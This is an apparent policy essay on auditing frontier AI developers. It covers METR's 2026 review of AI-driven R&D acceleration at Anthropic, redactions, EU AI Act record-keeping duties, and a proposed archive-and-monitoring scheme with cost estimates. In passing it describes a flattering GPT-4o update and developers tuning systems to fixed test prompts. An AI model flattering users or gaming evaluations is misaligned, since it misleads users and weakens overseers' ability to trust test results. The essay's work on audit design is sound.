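METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, examined Anthropic's internal records in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators spent 11 weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, with a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power used in training, staff numbers and employees' use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free access to its models for the work.

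METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, not how Claude had treated its users. But the work resembled a retrospective audit because METR had to compare recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis | Recent rate of improvement (earlier rate = 1) |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |
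| Anthropic's index of its models' capabilities | 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 |

METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, or Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. An evaluator with full access to a company's current data still can't measure the old models under the conditions of the time. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, but called that guess substantially uncertain.

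Access to internal data did let METR check Anthropic's public statements. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report in which Anthropic had cited a survey of its staff. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, a mistake that readers could not have found from Anthropic's summary alone. The survey was small, so a single answer mattered more, and METR thought the results were weak evidence even without the error.

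The wording of Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, shows a subtler problem. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version.

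The public sentence fairly summarized a central estimate below 2, but it didn't show how close to 2 the estimate was. The number mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

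Readers of METR's own work face a similar limit. Under the terms of access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published, but METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

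METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly. This matters because METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. Another analyst with the same data might have settled on a different figure.

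Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on 27 November 2026. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work.

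Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a good reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that can read it in private. Confidential access would let someone other than METR and Anthropic check the evidence without revealing it to competitors. But each extra reader makes a leak more likely, and the committee would need people with the technical knowledge to interpret the evidence.

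## Records that would make later audits possible

Byrne asked for a report that still existed, but even a regulator with strong powers can't obtain records that a developer never made or has already deleted. A later audit therefore depends partly on which records the law requires organisations to keep.

### What the law makes organisations keep

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that public bodies use to grant or withdraw essential benefits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's current wording with the changes marked.

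| Rules | Record | How long | Who may see it | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation and quality procedures | 10 years from release or first use | National authorities | Most existing systems, until their design changes significantly |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs | At least six months | National authorities, if they give reasons | The same systems, and logs that neither supplier nor user controls |
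| AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation of training, testing and results | 10 years for the copy held by a foreign developer's EU representative | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Open models without "systemic risk" |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) | Earlier versions of that documentation | 10 years from release | The AI Office | Developers that don't sign |
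| California's frontier AI law (2025) | Full text behind any redactions in published safety documents | Five years | State authorities enforcing the law | Models trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer |

None of these rules requires a developer to keep a model's weights.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who checked it. The benefits office's logs would only have to help people spot risks and monitor the system. A supplier might meet that standard without storing the features behind each score.

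Logs must be kept for at least six months, and for a period that suits the system's purpose. An office that hears appeals after a year should keep its logs for longer, but it decides this itself, and data-protection law may also shorten the period. The Dutch government is repaying students for measures that go back to 2012. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement, but the relevant logs may have been deleted after six months.

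The high-risk rules apply to systems already in use only after a significant change in design, and a supplier can go on selling an unchanged model to new customers without meeting them. This gives suppliers a reason not to call a change significant, and an outsider without a record of the changes can't easily prove them wrong.

Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The benefits office's fraud model would be 14 years old by then. On a literal reading of the Act, the model's 10-year documentation period would have ended in 2026, before the duty began, although a regulator might count from a later version. If the model is too simple to count as AI under the Commission's guidelines, the Act doesn't apply to it.

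The EU AI Act requires each EU country to decide how documentation will stay available if a supplier goes bankrupt or closes (*Article 18*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to describe how they trained and tested a model. It doesn't require them to preserve the model itself, and it sets no retention period for their own copy of the description. The code of practice fills part of this gap, but it is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025.

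The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office a more useful power, which is to order a company to keep any data and documents needed to check compliance and to provide access to its AI systems. The power covers products that a developer builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It generally doesn't cover an assistant that another organisation builds on the same model. A retention order also can't recover conversations that the developer deleted before the order was issued.

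New York's RAISE Act is aimed at much the same developers as California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required them to keep records of their safety tests, detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, for as long as a model was in use plus five years. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The June version is still a good template for a retention rule, because a period that starts when use ends can't run out while people are still using the system.

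### A record scheme for frontier developers

Abraham and Bucknall point out that current duties mostly apply to the model, while users deal with a larger system of prompts, filters and routing rules, which the developer can change without changing the model. A useful record has to cover both the model and the system around it.

| Record | What the developer would keep | Obstacle it removes |
|---|---|---|
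| Archived weights | Every version that customers used, with a content hash published at release | Nobody can rerun a retired model |
| Dated configurations | System prompts, filters, routing rules, settings and serving software | Nobody can tell a changed model from a change around it |
| Version stamps | For each answer, a request number, the time, the hash of the weights and the configuration number | Nobody knows which version answered |
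| Sampled logs | A random share of requests and answers, with each one's chance of selection | Complaints reveal only the faults that users noticed |
| Fixed tests | All answers to the same prompts, collected again at every change | There is no baseline from before the change |
| Persistent identifiers | One name for each fixed version, never reused, and a dated list of what each alias pointed to | Published test results don't lead to the product people used |
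| Reasons for reclassification | Who changed a system's risk class or approved use, when and why | A safer system looks the same as a new label |

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a similar file for US agencies. This "Model and System Dossier" would cover the purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions of each AI system an agency uses in an official action.

Suppose the benefits office's assistant writes on 3 March 2027 that a claimant has been "evasive", and the claimant complains two years later. The office gives the developer the request number. The developer finds the version stamp, loads the archived weights, checks them against the published hash and restores the configuration. It then runs the model on the same file 200 times, because a single run might differ by chance.

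If the new configuration calls the claimant evasive in 3 of the 200 runs, and the configuration from the day before also does so in 3, the claimant was probably unlucky. If the new one does so in 60 and the old one in 3, the developer changed something overnight that made the assistant harsher. The version stamps then show which other requests received the new configuration, so the office can look for other claimants it should compensate.

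Facchini also argues that every response should identify the version that produced it. A model's name isn't enough, because the pattern of bias that Facchini measured in gpt-4.1 changed within a year under the same identifier. The version label would also need to include the configuration.

Sampled logs are better for studying a whole service than a single customer. If the benefits office requests 50,000 summaries a year and the developer keeps one request in 10,000, the sample will contain about five of the office's requests. At the same rate, a service handling a billion requests a day would keep 100,000 records daily, enough to find a fault that affects 0.8 percent of answers.

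The developer should keep the model's answers to the fixed tests as well as the scores. OpenAI had no test that could have stopped its flattering update in April 2025. With saved answers from before and after the update, an auditor could still grade both sets for flattery, even though nobody had thought to do so at the time.

### What only the customer can keep

Much of this scheme comes from audits of public agencies, which make decisions about identifiable people and often learn what happened to them. A frontier developer usually doesn't know whether a file describes a real person, whether an investigator believed the summary, or whether the claimant won an appeal, so its records can show how the assistant behaved but not what effect it had.

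The benefits office has to keep the file and instructions it sent, the summary and request number it received, the investigator's edits, the action that followed and the later findings. At 20 kilobytes a request, the text of a year's 50,000 summaries and their source files takes up about one gigabyte. Linking these records to the case system and protecting them is most of the work.

Splitting the record like this also lets the developer delete the claimant's file after 30 days and keep only the version stamp. To show later that the office hasn't altered a summary, the developer could store a hash of it. A short answer is easy to work out from its hash, since anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and compare. The software should therefore add a long random number before hashing, and the office should keep that number with the summary.

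The office should agree on these records with the developer before it starts using the assistant. Under the AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system needs a written agreement with the company whose model it uses, covering information, technical access and other help. An office that turns a general assistant into a high-risk system takes on the supplier's duties, and the assistant's original supplier has to help with documents and testing. But the original supplier does not have to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which could leave the office with all the duties and little of the information it needs to meet them.

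Outcomes are harder to track for chatbots, because there is no organisation between the developer and the user to record them. A sample of conversations may show that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, but it usually won't show whether anyone followed it. Researchers could ask users to share their conversations and describe what happened next. The results would be weaker evidence than an agency's outcome records, because only volunteers would take part.

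### When a change should lead to disclosure or a new audit

New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools, and Facchini notes that the result counts as evidence for up to a year. A yearly deadline is easy to enforce, but a developer can replace the model the day after the audit. Facchini would instead require a new audit when the model changes, and would make developers announce changes. Notice periods would not be enough if they existed only in documents the developer can edit.

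Laws use terms such as "substantial modification" without saying how much a system's behaviour has to change to count. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks or in what the model refuses, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the system again in full |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of fixed prompts move beyond a set distance | Update the documentation |
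| Component | A change to a system prompt, filter, routing rule, tool or similar part | Disclose the change within a fixed period |

They describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative, and past failures suggest that the choice of tests matters as much as the threshold. The capability trigger might have missed GPT-4o's flattery, because a model can become much more flattering without refusing more or fewer requests. The drift trigger would have been more likely to catch it. A component trigger would probably have recorded the routine change that worsened Anthropic's routing fault in August 2025, but only as one harmless-looking entry among many.

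A threshold can also miss a series of small changes. Suppose a developer reports any update that changes the assistant's rate of "yes" answers by more than 2 percentage points. Ten updates that each lower the rate by 1 point would go unreported, even though together they lower it by 10 points. The developer should therefore compare each update with the last fully evaluated version as well as with the previous one.

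Abraham and Bucknall warn that developers may tune their systems to the test prompts while behaviour on other prompts changes. They suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones. Rotation makes it harder to compare results over several years, so some of the prompts should stay the same.

Caputo makes a related proposal for government, that an agency should need a new legal process when an update in effect amends the rule the system applies. At the benefits office, raising the threshold from 70 to 75 might count as such an amendment, although the model's developer might never hear about it.

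Outsiders also need permission to check whether developers disclose what they should. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models under a clause on competing uses. Abraham and Bucknall cite press reports that benchmarking was among the concerns. They propose legal protection for good-faith testing by auditors and researchers, who might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the developer. A developer notified before a test could prepare for it, so it would be better to require notice afterwards.

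### What the records would cost

Developers don't publish most of the figures needed for a cost estimate, so this estimate assumes a developer that releases 20 versions a year and keeps everything for 10 years. Each version has 2 trillion weights of 2 bytes each, or 4 terabytes. The developer answers a billion requests a day, stores three copies of everything and pays $240 a year per terabyte for storage. The costs are for the tenth year, when the archive reaches its full size.

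| Item | Further assumptions | Cost in the tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| Archived weights | 200 versions | $0.6 million |
| Version stamps for all answers | 500 bytes each | $1.3 million |
| Full text of one request in 1,000 | 20 kilobytes each, including the answer | $0.05 million |
| Fixed tests | 200 changes a year, 100,000 answers each time, one cent an answer | $0.2 million |
| Old models started on request | 10 audits of 100 hours, each using 32 chips at $3 an hour | $0.1 million |
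| Keeping old serving software usable | Five engineers at $500,000 each | $2.5 million |
| **Total** | | **About $4.7 million** |

Most of the value comes from saving the weights and being able to start an old model within a few days. An auditor rarely needs the full text of every request or all 200 old models running day and night. Storing the full text would cost about $53 million instead of $50,000, and keeping the models running would cost about $168 million.

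Some of these assumptions could be far off. AI agents often send much longer requests than people do, and an average of 200 kilobytes would make the text 10 times as expensive to store. Old models may also need chips that are no longer on sale, so engineers might have to adapt the software and check that the model still gives the same answers. The estimate leaves out security and legal work, which could easily cost more than the storage.

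A small developer might have one-thousandth of the requests but would still need somebody to maintain the old software. Exempting small companies would leave gaps, since the supplier of a benefits model may well be small. The AI Act instead lets smaller companies use a simplified form for technical documentation. A retention rule could similarly require them to keep the model, its settings and its test results, but not to promise to run it on short notice.

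### Privacy, theft and lawsuits

Privacy is the strongest objection to large archives. European data-protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and keep it only as long as necessary, and the 2026 amendments confirm that it applies to data processed under the AI Act. Version stamps raise fewer privacy problems than conversations because they contain no text, though the benefits office can still link a request number to a claimant. Sampled conversations will mention illnesses, debts and family disputes. Removing names helps, but other details may still identify someone.

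A person with a complaint may instead want the records kept, because deletion can destroy the proof. The office could delete most files once the deadline for appeals has passed and keep those under dispute. This wouldn't help people who discover years later that software played a part in the decision, so the office should tell claimants about the assistant while they can still ask the office to keep their records.

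Under the amended Act, organisations can use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias only when other data won't do. They can't pass the data to anyone else, and they have to delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A later auditor therefore can't repeat the analysis from the original data. An organisation could prepare for this by keeping its analysis code and the counts for each group. The DUO auditors worked from similar counts, which the statistics office supplied.

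Stored weights could attract thieves, who could run a stolen model without filters and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Old models are usually less capable than new ones, but some could still do harm. Keeping the weights encrypted and offline would reduce the risk, especially if no single employee could unlock them. Storing weights for audits adds little risk at a developer like Anthropic, which has already promised to keep its old weights, and more at one that would otherwise delete them.

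Companies may also worry that records will help people sue them. A company that voluntarily keeps detailed logs might face more evidence in court than a competitor that deletes everything. A law requiring both to keep such logs would remove this disadvantage. Records can protect a company too, for example by showing that a faulty version never handled the claimant's request.

Caputo's proposal would give US agencies another reason to keep good records. Courts reviewing an agency's use of AI would defer to the agency if it had audited the system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, so one evaluation could support many decisions. But courts might defer to a weak audit, such as one that tested the model before an update and didn't examine how officials used it. Before deferring, a court should at least ask which version the auditors tested and whether the agency was still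 using it.

### Ways to protect an archive

Trade secrets are a good reason to restrict access to an archive but a weaker reason not to keep one. Developers and regulators could combine several protections.

| Protection | What it achieves | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow, in which an outside body stores an encrypted copy | The model survives if the developer closes or deletes it | Provide people who know how to run the model; remove the risk of theft |
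| Sampling | The developer stores far fewer private conversations | Settle one person's case |
| Hashing | An auditor can detect a swapped or altered file without seeing it in advance | Recover a deleted file |
| Access for regulators only | Secrets stay away from competitors | Let the public check the regulator's conclusions |

Storing a copy of the weights in escrow gives thieves another place to attack, so it would be safer for the developer to keep the weights and publish their hashes. A regulator could visit, recalculate the hash and run its tests on the developer's machines without the weights leaving the building. The escrow copy could stay locked unless the developer shut down or broke its promise to keep the original. The escrow copy should also include the serving software and configurations, because the weights alone wouldn't reproduce the service.

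The AI Act already requires authorities to keep technical documentation and trade secrets confidential. The 2026 amendments also let the AI Office appoint independent experts and auditors, which could ease the shortage of people who can interpret the evidence. If only regulators had access, the public would still be in much the same position as readers of METR's redacted assessment. The regulator could reduce this problem by publishing its methods, the hash of the version it tested and its main results, and letting a second team repeat the analysis.

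### Monitoring instead of an archive

A developer or customer could decide to spend the money on continuous monitoring instead. Facchini recommends that organisations constantly check the served models they use, because the developer decides when an old audit stops being accurate. A daily test can reveal a change while the office can still switch the assistant off, whereas auditors using an archive may explain the change five years later, after thousands of claimants have received worse summaries. Monitoring with invented files also requires no personal data from claimants.

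A small office with little money can sensibly start by running daily tests and keeping its own copies of real summaries, since it can't archive the developer's weights anyway. A developer has less excuse for choosing monitoring alone, because nobody else can preserve a closed model, and monitoring will cover only the problems that the developer's staff thought of.

Monitoring also produces an archive if the office saves the assistant's answers as well as the pass or fail results. Even if the 2026 tests check only whether summaries are accurate, an auditor in 2031 could grade the saved answers for how they describe claimants with foreign names.
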